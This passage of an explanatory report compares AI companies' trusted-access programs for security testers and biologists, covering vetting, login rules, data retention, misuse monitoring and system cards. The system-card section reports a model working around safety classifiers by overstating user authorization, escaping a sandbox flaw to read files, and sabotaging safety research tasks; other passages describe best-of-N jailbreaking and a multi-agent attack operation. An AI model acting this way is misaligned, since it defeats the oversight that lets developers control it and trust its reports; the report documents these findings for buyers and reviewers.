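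OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion concerns benefit as much as safety, so it may favor someone who maintains widely used open-source software over an equally honest consultant with a few private clients.

Anthropic's rules are easier to prepare for because they list the documents that count for Red Team Access. OpenAI's help pages describe what it considers for Red but don't include a comparable list. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant may get another attempt, but might not know what to change.

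The process can also fail because of the company's own mistakes. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification of individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and apologized. It invited them to reapply but did not guarantee approval.

### One penetration tester, four applications

How much access a penetration tester can get depends heavily on whom she works for, even if she has eight years of experience and an OSCP certificate, which requires breaking into practice systems in a timed exam.

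An offensive security professional who applies to Anthropic as an individual can get only Defense Access. She shows her ID, describes her work and should hear back in about two days. She can then use Mythos 5.2 to study malware or confirm a reported flaw, including in her own bug bounty work. Anthropic will still block most of the offensive work she does for a living, regardless of her experience or certificate. At OpenAI, she can apply for the Blue tier but not Red.

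Suppose she instead registers a one-person firm in September and applies in December. The firm can apply for Red Team Access if it uses an API or Enterprise account, but it fails the requirements for smaller firms because it is less than a year old and has only one certified tester. It could still qualify through a recent CVE credit in its own name. She might use Fable to find the flaw, since Anthropic lets everyone use it to search source code for flaws. As models make flaws easier to find, a single credit becomes weaker evidence of an established testing business.

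A small, three-year-old firm has a much better chance. With two certified testers, a website describing its services and a redacted report from a recent job, it meets the requirements even without a CVE credit or an accreditation. It should expect to wait more than two weeks because of current delays.

Red Team Access covers only work on a firm's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needs separate approval to offer a managed service. Approval takes about a week. The firm has to explain who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. If it starts serving clients without this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

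OpenAI's rules are less clear for such a firm. Its main Daybreak page allows tests of other people's systems with explicit permission, but the onboarding guide excludes security services that a company offers to outsiders. OpenAI directs businesses with external customers to its Daybreak Partner Program. A testing firm should ask OpenAI before using ordinary Daybreak access on client work.

The tester's best route to Red Team Access may be a job on a bank's in-house team. The bank probably already has a security certificate or an annual report that proves it has a security program. It can name the team, confirm that it approves tests in advance, and supply a redacted internal report. If it counts as critical infrastructure, it must also show its listing in a sector registry. The tester may not need her OSCP certificate, because the redacted report can take its place. Her work on the bank's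 own systems also fits the internal-use rules of both companies.

If the bank hires an outside firm for the tests, however, Anthropic expects that firm to apply for itself.

### Credits for scientists

Anthropic judges applications to its AI for Science program on the team's credentials in its field and in AI, the project's potential impact, and whether Claude would be useful for the work, according to the program's help page. The official rules of August 2026 add a biosecurity assessment, meant to keep the program from speeding up harmful research. The highest-scoring eligible applications receive credits. Residents of some countries, including China, Iran and Russia, can't take part, and Anthropic may ask winners to sign an affidavit that they have followed the rules.

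Researchers who receive credits are still subject to the usual safeguards by default. Anthropic says the program gives no access to non-public models and no exemption from its usage policy. This applies even to researchers who study jailbreaks, so they risk enforcement action for the work they proposed. Passing the biosecurity assessment doesn't turn off the biology filter either. A looser filter would apply to anything the team later asked, not just the proposal that was assessed.

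There has been at least one partial exception. In July 2026, Anthropic offered credits for research on rare diseases and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

For the discounted lab plan, Anthropic verifies the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the lab. The plan covers accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. Like the credits, the plan leaves the biology filter in place.

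OpenAI also has programs for academics, separate from its biology access. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is for faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field within the past three years. The researcher access program gives API credits for work on topics such as AI safety. The credits may take up to four weeks to arrive after a decision and expire after a year. These researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, but they can appeal if they think OpenAI suspended them by mistake.

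### Looser safeguards for biologists

Biologists who need fuller answers have to apply to other programs. Anthropic developed its life sciences program in partnership with the US government. The first participants had enrolled by late August, and in September Anthropic said it expected to open enrollment to scientists soon. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The August and September announcements did not cover what evidence applicants would need or how long a decision would take, so scientists should check the current application page before preparing documents.

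Applicants to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organization, and a research purpose that fits its mission. A university laboratory developing a vaccine would meet these requirements more easily than a software company that had just become interested in viruses.

For the separate special-access program, which allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics, OpenAI also considers the institution's biosafety and security controls.

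Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers of the GPT-Rosalind program, which OpenAI started in April 2026 for its most capable biology models. At the time, researchers were warning that AI models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens.

The program now has two levels, Discovery and the higher-level Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses a Rosalind 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research. Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited number of organizations can use. An organization with Discovery access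 must pass another review to get Research access.

Someone with authority to represent the organization applies to OpenAI, verifies the organization, and describes the research and its intended use. OpenAI's *Request access* sets out three criteria: the organization should do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong safety oversight, and limit access to people with an approved need. Oversight includes ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator has to accept the terms and prices before anyone can use the model.

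Labs at US universities without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, with their principal investigator leading the application. If the university has an agreement, the lab applies through its administrator or OpenAI account team. A lab isn't covered by another lab's approval just because its members have university email addresses.

Scientists should therefore check whether a program offers cheaper access or a less restricted model. The Academic Plan is unusual in offering both.

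| Program | Cheaper or free use | Looser safeguards or a specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI for Science | Yes, up to $50,000 in credits per project | Generally no; possible exemptions for rare disease projects |
| Anthropic: Team plan for scientists | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: researcher access program | Yes, API credits | No exemption from usage policies |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Not its purpose | Yes, for biology |
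| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Not its purpose | Mainline models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind for institutions | No, institutions pay for use | Yes |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Academic Plan | Yes, free seats but no API credits | Yes |

### What companies check and what they take on trust

AI companies can check an applicant's identity and history much more easily than its daily conduct. Anthropic can look up an accreditation in a public directory. It has no such directory for background checks or for whether an applicant controls its employees' devices, so applicants attest to these. Anthropic can enforce some of what applicants promise through its software. In the developer console, for example, a workspace stays inactive until its login keys meet the program's requirements.

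Some evidence falls between proof and attestation. A redacted test report is a real document, but the applicant wrote it and chose what to hide. A client reference is stronger if Anthropic contacts the client. Documents from an auditor or accreditation body show that an outsider has examined the applicant, though not necessarily the work it wants to use Claude for.

Permission to test a system makes a penetration test legal, but it is the hardest part to check. An in-house team only has to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and Anthropic's list of evidence does not include the approvals. A small firm may show a contract from a past job, but that does not show whose systems it will test next.

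OpenAI's biology programs also rely heavily on attestation. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind certify that their form is accurate, then go through a government ID check and provide basic business information. An OpenAI employee reviews the submission, but the request page does not mention inspecting the organization's controls. Customers of Trusted Access for Biology Research declare that they have ways to report misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and a named person who oversees access.

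Attestations still have legal force, because a false answer on the biology form is a material breach of contract that lets OpenAI end access without a refund. The customer also has to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain costs if its own misuse leads to claims against OpenAI. These terms are more likely to deter a drug company, which has money and a reputation to lose, than someone hiding behind a shell company, who may have neither.

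### Why good credentials are weak evidence of intent

A malicious person may pass both identity and credential checks, which establish only who someone is and what they can do. An OSCP certificate, for example, shows that its holder can break into computers, a skill that is useful for honest testing but also makes a dishonest holder more dangerous. An honest applicant may also decide to misuse their access after approval, or have their account stolen.

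Affiliation has the same weakness, as a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 illustrates. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked Claude for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. An affiliation check might well have confirmed that the user did work at the institute.

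Other cases involved research on how bird flu adapts to mammals and on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic said intent is hard to identify in such work because scientists who develop vaccines often use the same methods as someone designing a pathogen. It declined to name the scientists and institutions, partly because doing so might harm legitimate research. So even after investigating, Anthropic was apparently unsure that all of the work was malicious, and a reviewer with only an application form would know much less.

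Vetting makes misuse harder. An attacker who wants Red Team Access has to build or take over an organization that meets the requirements, and give Anthropic details that could help investigators later. This should deter casual criminals, but it is a smaller obstacle for a government that can set up companies, or for an employee who already works at an approved one.

OpenAI accepts that vetting will not catch everyone. Its *Request Daybreak Access* argues that the checks work with the company's other safeguards to reduce the risk of harm. Besides vetting applicants, Anthropic bans some activities at every access level and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

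The argument is reasonable, but these layers of protection are not independent, because passing the first weakens the next. In Anthropic's own test, the safeguards blocked nothing at the Red Team Access tier, so if a malicious tester gets that access, the company has to rely much more on noticing the misuse and cutting off the account.

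## What approved users must accept: monitoring, data retention and account security

An AI company still faces three risks after approving the right applicant: the user may turn malicious, a thief may take over the account, or someone may pass the access on to people the company never checked. Login rules mainly protect against theft, while seat limits and rules about outside customers make access harder to pass on. A malicious insider can comply with all of these rules, so the company has to monitor how people use the model to catch one. That monitoring can conflict with the promises many businesses have made to their own clients that no outsider will see their data.

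### Protecting the account

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a code sent to a phone, an attacker can trick the user into entering it on a fake login page. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site. Security teams call such methods phishing-resistant.

Individuals who want to keep OpenAI's Daybreak access need a physical key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard. Their passkey (a login credential that replaces the password) has to stay on a physical key that nobody can copy, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave a deadline of September 1, 2026, after which accounts without a key would return to standard access. OpenAI now lists October 1 as the deadline for existing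 individual users, so it may have given them another month.

A user who turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's set of stronger login rules, can lose access to Daybreak and has to repeat the ID check, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who has lost their keys but saved a recovery code must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. Someone who has lost both may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the login. That restriction also prevents a thief from getting in by deceiving support staff.

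A hardware key usually needs a person to tap it, so programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the string can use the account until the key expires or its owner cancels it. Anthropic has therefore been shortening the life of these keys in its Cyber Verification Program and will soon stop accepting them at every level.

| Access level | Login | API keys | Other controls | Approved users |
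|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, before December 15, 2026 | Multi-factor | Must expire within seven days | None listed | No default limit |
| Defense Access, from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Not allowed | None listed | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Turned off | Company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | 75 |
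| Specialized Access | The same, plus single sign-on | Turned off | The same as Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection | 25 |

Applicants for the two higher levels attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but the developer console then requires them to disable the keys entirely. Teams should plan to work without API keys.

Anthropic recommends that customers switch to Workload Identity Federation. With this method, the customer's own identity system verifies a program's identity, and the program then gets a temporary credential. A thief who copies the credential can use it only briefly, but a thief who controls the customer's computer may be able to keep requesting new ones.

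For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires an address allowlist and accepts an organization's requests only from the internet addresses on it. Someone who stole a bank's key would have to send requests through the bank's network to use it.

### Keeping access within the approved group

Strong logins don't stop an approved employee from sharing access, so Anthropic also limits the number of users. If an organization exceeds its limit in the developer console, every workspace loses its program access until the number falls. Anthropic counts every administrator of the organization toward the limit, even those who never test anything. A company with 20 administrators would have five places left for testers under Specialized Access.

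Anthropic tells organizations with more than one access level to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A credential stolen from the defensive team's workspace then doesn't open the penetration testers'. OpenAI requires a separate API project for Daybreak, and only an organization owner can change the project's Daybreak settings.

Approval from Anthropic normally covers only internal use, which includes independent bug bounty research. Serving customers requires a further approval that covers a single service or product, so a firm that sells both penetration tests and a scanning tool has to apply twice. The rules depend on how much control the customer gets.

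| What the firm sells | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| A service in which its own staff use Claude and review the results | Allowed with separate approval |
| A product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output | Allowed with separate approval, for defensive work only and with data retention on |
| A product that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet allowed |

In effect, these rules let an approved firm sell the work it does with Mythos but bar it from reselling access to Mythos with looser safeguards, because Anthropic hasn't checked the firm's clients.

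A software platform that passes requests to Claude can't extend its own approval to its users. According to a copy of the June 2026 documentation for Cursor, a coding tool, kept by Tech Dev Notes, an organization could apply through Cursor, but Anthropic made the decision and signed the agreement directly with the organization. Anthropic now offers Defense and Red Team Access through such platforms, but not Specialized Access.

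None of these rules would stop a tester from running a few requests for a friend, and someone would have to look at the requests to notice it.

### Why monitoring conflicts with confidentiality

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might come from an honest administrator, but together they suggest a break-in.

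Some attackers deliberately spread their attacks across many prompts or sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's September threat report describes an AI agent that assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

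Stolen business accounts are also hard to detect from single requests, because the thief's requests may look like the employee's. Anthropic has seen such thefts, and argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it can find them only by comparing activity over time and across accounts. This comparison requires someone to store the conversations.

Many businesses find it difficult to let another company store their data. A bank that does so may have to notify its customers, change contracts and meet its own audit rules. Law firms handle privileged documents and drug companies handle safety reports, both of which only certain people may read. Security teams also have reason to worry, because their conversations may describe flaws their employer hasn't fixed.

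### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. It then automatically deletes the prompts and answers unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The rule mainly affected organizations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

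By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, organizations can keep zero retention for older models in workspaces where nobody can use Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and saw a real risk to its business if competitors didn't follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had argued for storing data for a meaningful period but had given no specific argument for 30 days. A patient attacker could spread the work over more than a month.

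The Cyber Verification Program requires approved security users to accept data retention on all its models, including Opus and Sonnet models that are otherwise exempt from the 30-day rule. A company that uses Opus 5.5 with zero retention may therefore have to accept retention to get looser safeguards.

Some companies are exempt from data retention. In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable for internal business applications. Organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero retention for internal work. Eligible program customers who already had zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement is available. Filters still check exempt customers' requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw an exemption, for example after misuse.

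### Checking data that the customer keeps

The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on September 1 and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Prompts and answers go to storage that the customer provides in its own cloud account, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Temporary copies are soon deleted.

Anthropic's software then looks for patterns in the stored conversations. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer still has to keep them for 30 days and that the cloud service runs occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds something suspicious, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged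 conversations. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which gets its own alert but can't open the conversations.

The customer therefore needs staff to handle the alerts and may need its own logs. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reported from the beta's documentation that even the customer's employees can't directly read the encrypted safety records. It also found that the zero-retention arrangement doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. A bank that uploads client files this way might still leave data with Anthropic.

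Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. Some of Anthropic's help pages still describe the system as unavailable, so an approved security team should ask whether joining the beta meets the program's retention rule.

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August and now lists in its developer documentation. OpenAI had already offered zero data retention with automated checks on each interaction. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an additional check across related interactions, while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

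OpenAI can restrict an account based on such an alert without reading the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal and choose to share the relevant material. This protects confidentiality, but an honest penetration tester may have to disclose sensitive work to regain access.

OpenAI also sets conditions on zero retention. By default, it keeps API logs for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to exclude their content. Even after approval, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention with written notice. It can then move the customer to Private Retention or, to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention. Under every arrangement, it keeps for manual review any images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

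| Arrangement | Where the conversations are stored | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: standard rule for direct customers | Anthropic, for 30 days | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic: temporary zero retention | Not stored | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's security team |
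| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI reviewers |

Joining Daybreak doesn't in itself change an organization's retention settings, unlike joining Anthropic's program. But OpenAI requires projects with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

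### Why the cloud provider matters

A customer can buy the same Claude model through several cloud services, which differ in who stores the data and who can review it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers two of them. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the stored data as it does for direct customers. On Bedrock, AWS stores the data itself.

In June, AWS required Bedrock customers to agree to share their data with the model provider before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock no longer shares customers' content with model providers, and AWS staff carry out any human review that a provider requires. Customers must turn on this setting to use Fable 5 or 5.1. If a customer has forbidden all retention, Bedrock blocks the request instead of storing the data.

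This arrangement does not meet the requirements of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default and says Bedrock doesn't yet support it. That seems to conflict with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which allows AWS staff to review flagged Fable traffic. Anthropic may want its own reviewers to see the flags, or the AWS process may not cover the program.

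For now, Bedrock customers can join the program only if they have a data retention exemption, which removes the requirement that Bedrock can't meet. Anthropic also plans to admit customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A small security company without an exemption can use Claude Platform on AWS instead, if it accepts that Anthropic will store its data.

AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 through December 31, 2026, and will then store all their traffic for up to 30 days. It plans to let customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards use their own storage and encryption keys.

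On Google's Agent Platform, Google normally keeps the stored data, but to use the Cyber Verification Program there, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Microsoft's Foundry sets retention for a whole subscription, so a company with zero retention needs a second subscription for Fable or Mythos. Foundry doesn't support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards yet.

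Data retention rules are lighter for OpenAI's models on Bedrock. AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, for automated checks, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing. Daybreak is also available on Bedrock, but OpenAI still has to approve the customer.

### Are exempt companies watched less closely?

Anthropic probably monitors some large customers less closely than small ones. A freelance bug hunter with Defense Access on a Pro plan must let Anthropic store her conversations, and its reviewers may read any that its systems flag. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June rule would still apply to subscribers without enterprise plans.

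A bank with an exemption and Red Team Access could do riskier work while Anthropic stored nothing. Anthropic's filters would still check each request and might flag suspicious ones, but in Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 they blocked nothing at that level. Anthropic itself argues that checking requests one at a time isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

The bank may make up for some of this. It has to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and large companies often monitor their staff for insider threats, while the freelancer has no employer to watch her. But a bank has reasons to keep quiet about an employee's misconduct, so its monitoring can't fully replace an outsider's.

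Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should narrow the gap by restoring automated checks across many requests. Anthropic would still depend on the customer to investigate and report honestly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published detection rates for the different arrangements, so there is no direct evidence that more misuse goes unnoticed among exempt customers.

OpenAI has closed part of the same gap for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring Private Safety Processing for zero retention, but its general Daybreak rules don't require this for other models. A Daybreak Red customer who uses GPT-6 Astra with ordinary zero retention may therefore get fewer refusals while OpenAI only checks each interaction separately.

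## What documentation each group of users receives

Approved users receive more documents than the public, but most of these cover the users' own duties, such as accepting monitoring and securing their accounts. They mostly rely on the same system card as everyone else to learn what the model can do and how it fails. Outside evaluators and regulators can see more documentation, because the developer invites them to or the law lets them request it.

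The table is current as of early December 2026. "Not established" marks a question to put to the company, since the document may still exist.

| Group | Main documents | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Public and developers | System cards, public risk reports, developer documentation, many program guides | Whether OpenAI's Cyber models and Google's specialized cybersecurity models have full cards of their own |
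| Enterprise customers | The same, plus a contract and any addenda, for example on data retention | Which security audit reports each company shares, and whether they cover the newest monitoring systems |
| Trusted access users | The same as the public, plus the program's terms | Whether they get test results for their own access level, or a fuller guide after approval |
| Outside evaluators | Public documents, plus private material the developer shares, such as the fuller version of Anthropic's risk report that METR read | Whether OpenAI or Google writes a comparable private report |
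| Regulators | In the EU, technical documentation on request; in California, confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Whether the EU has requested documentation on a Mythos model |

Program guides explain who qualifies for access, which tasks each level allows and how an administrator turns it on. They are a poor source on safety because they describe the rules but not how well the filters enforce them. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 at different access levels, and an approved team would want similar results for every model it can use.

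A contract addendum adds terms for one customer or program. For a bank, a clause on who may read its prompts can matter more than any benchmark. Buyers also commonly ask for a security audit report, such as a SOC 2 Type II, for which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The report can help the bank decide whether to trust a provider with client files, but it wouldn't normally show whether the model's filters stop an attacker.

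### What a system card contains

Anthropic issued one card of more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. In each section, Anthropic states which of the two configurations it tested.

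In the card's section on catastrophic risks, Anthropic uses test results to judge whether a model passes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team needs to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of the higher one. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

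A good card also reports unflattering results. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

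Cards give much less detail about how a company built the model. Anthropic describes the training data for version 5.1 only in general terms, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose several things about version 5, including its parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods.

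Companies also revise their cards after publication. The day after releasing the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. In the card for version 5, Anthropic corrected its account of how it graded one benchmark, and rewrote its description of the limits on AI development requests after changing those limits. Citations of a card should include the date of the copy used.

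### How much of a card outsiders can check

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, examined the version 5 card while the US export order kept both models offline. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, based on how openly each company reported its work and how much of that work an outsider could verify. The researchers didn't test the models.

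Several of the strongest benchmark results failed that test. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others needed a very large computing budget or a configuration unavailable through the public API. Simula found similar practices across the industry, so a buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing OpenAI or Google.

Access tiers make published benchmark scores harder to verify. A researcher with enough money can rerun a published benchmark on Fable, but checking a Mythos result requires access to Mythos. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. The scores that tell an applicant most about the restricted version are therefore among the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

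Simula credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors' models. Contamination happens when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, so its score overstates its ability. But Simula also criticized Anthropic for leaving out some details about contamination that it used to provide.

Simula's most serious complaint was that Anthropic had quietly placed poor safety results under a reassuring headline. Anthropic reported in the card that the UK's AI institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to evaluate its behavior. Anthropic also reported weaker protection against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads and poorer handling of self-harm risks. Simula saw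 comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of taste. The full card includes the results, but few buyers will read hundreds of pages. Those who read only the summary would benefit from at least checking the comparisons with the previous model, where a decline is easiest to spot.

Even an accurate card may describe a different system from the one a customer uses today. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied whether outsiders could link the safety documents of nine AI developers to the models those developers were serving. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, seven published quantitative safety results, and six compared versions. But none published enough for an outsider to trace an API answer to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

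Abraham and Bucknall also scored the companies on how well they disclosed changes after release. OpenAI got 23 of 37 points, Anthropic 20 and Google 18, and the nine companies averaged 16.4. One person did the scoring and a coauthor checked the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little. A low score means that customers would have trouble noticing if a company secretly swapped its models, but it doesn't suggest that the company has done so.

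Filter changes are a particular problem for access tiers because a company can make them without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed filter change as a silent update if it materially affects what users see. Anthropic announced the new classifier it trained for Fable 5 in June. If it hadn't, the card's figures on blocked requests could have become outdated without users knowing why.

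### What buyers, developers and safety reviewers still need

Buyers need to know how a model performs on their own work, and even accurate benchmark scores can mislead them. For example, Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 gives scores at each model's highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise, so a company that chooses a cheaper setting may get weaker results.

Local testing can also reveal failures that a general system card wouldn't cover. Simula's *State of AI in Norway* tested 21 language models in Norwegian situations where a simulated user kept pressing for a bad answer. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently made false claims, 85–92% of responses were critical failures. The models lacked the extra safeguards that most products add, so these rates don't carry over to Fable or ChatGPT. But the models often answered correctly at first and gave way later, which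 single-question tests would miss. Simula concluded that nobody should treat a system card as independent safety assurance, and that organizations with high-risk uses need independent tests in their own setting.

Developers need details that affect their software. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's filters flagged an API request, the developer got a refusal unless they had enabled a retry on Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus appeared in a log entry separate from the answer. A developer who didn't know this might blame Fable for a poor answer that Opus had written.

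Model names cause a similar problem because they can stay the same when the underlying model changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions of its model since May 2024. Anthropic also moves its short names to newer versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies published a central list showing which dated version each short name stood for. Developers who use these models can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version where the company offers one, but the filters around that version may still change.

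A safety reviewer needs to know exactly which configuration the company tested and enough about the method to repeat the test or find its flaws. For a tiered model, the reviewer also needs the filters' error rates at each access level. Six of the nine developers had legal terms that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage outside testing.

### A full card for a restricted model

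Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company fully documenting a model without offering it to the public. Anthropic published the model's system card on April 7, 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the card ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model without a commercial release.

Anthropic gave two reasons for writing the card. It considered the model important to document and learn about even though it was not generally available, and it planned to use the findings when releasing later models and designing their safeguards. The card also helped people outside the program. For example, a hospital without access to Mythos could learn that a model could now find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could patch its own systems faster.

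Anthropic also explained in the card that its safety policy hadn't required it to restrict the model. It judged catastrophic risk to be low under that policy, and limited access because broad release might speed up cyberattacks. Someone who knew only about the restriction might reasonably have assumed that the model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds.

The card is long, but much of it did little to help a Glasswing partner decide how to use the model. The cybersecurity chapter is about seven pages, compared with about 90 for alignment and nearly 40 for model welfare. Anthropic put more of the technical detail on cybersecurity in a separate blog post. It put tests of everyday conversation, such as those for political bias and users' wellbeing, in an appendix because few people would use the model that way.

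Anthropic also disclosed problems with its own review, and these disclosures would help a safety reviewer more than another high benchmark score. Late in the process, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and placing too much trust in its methods for monitoring the model's written reasoning. It said it was relying more on subjective judgment as the model's abilities exceeded what its clearest tests could measure.

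OpenAI's Cyber models are harder to document than Mythos. A test of Fable's underlying abilities also applies to Mythos, but a card for an ordinary GPT-6 model can't replace one for GPT-6 Cyber, because specialized training may have changed both what the model can do and what it refuses.

The same applies to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber and the newer model in its Fairwind Program. Simula's comparison of the three companies' cards gives some indication of how they document their general models, but it doesn't establish what approved users of the specialized models receive. Applicants should ask OpenAI or Google for test results on the exact model offered and an explanation of how it differs from the public one.

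### Risk reports and what companies remove from them

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess all of its models and safeguards together, whereas a system card covers one new model and how it changes the overall risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long and that a new report appears every three to six months. That edition also described an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

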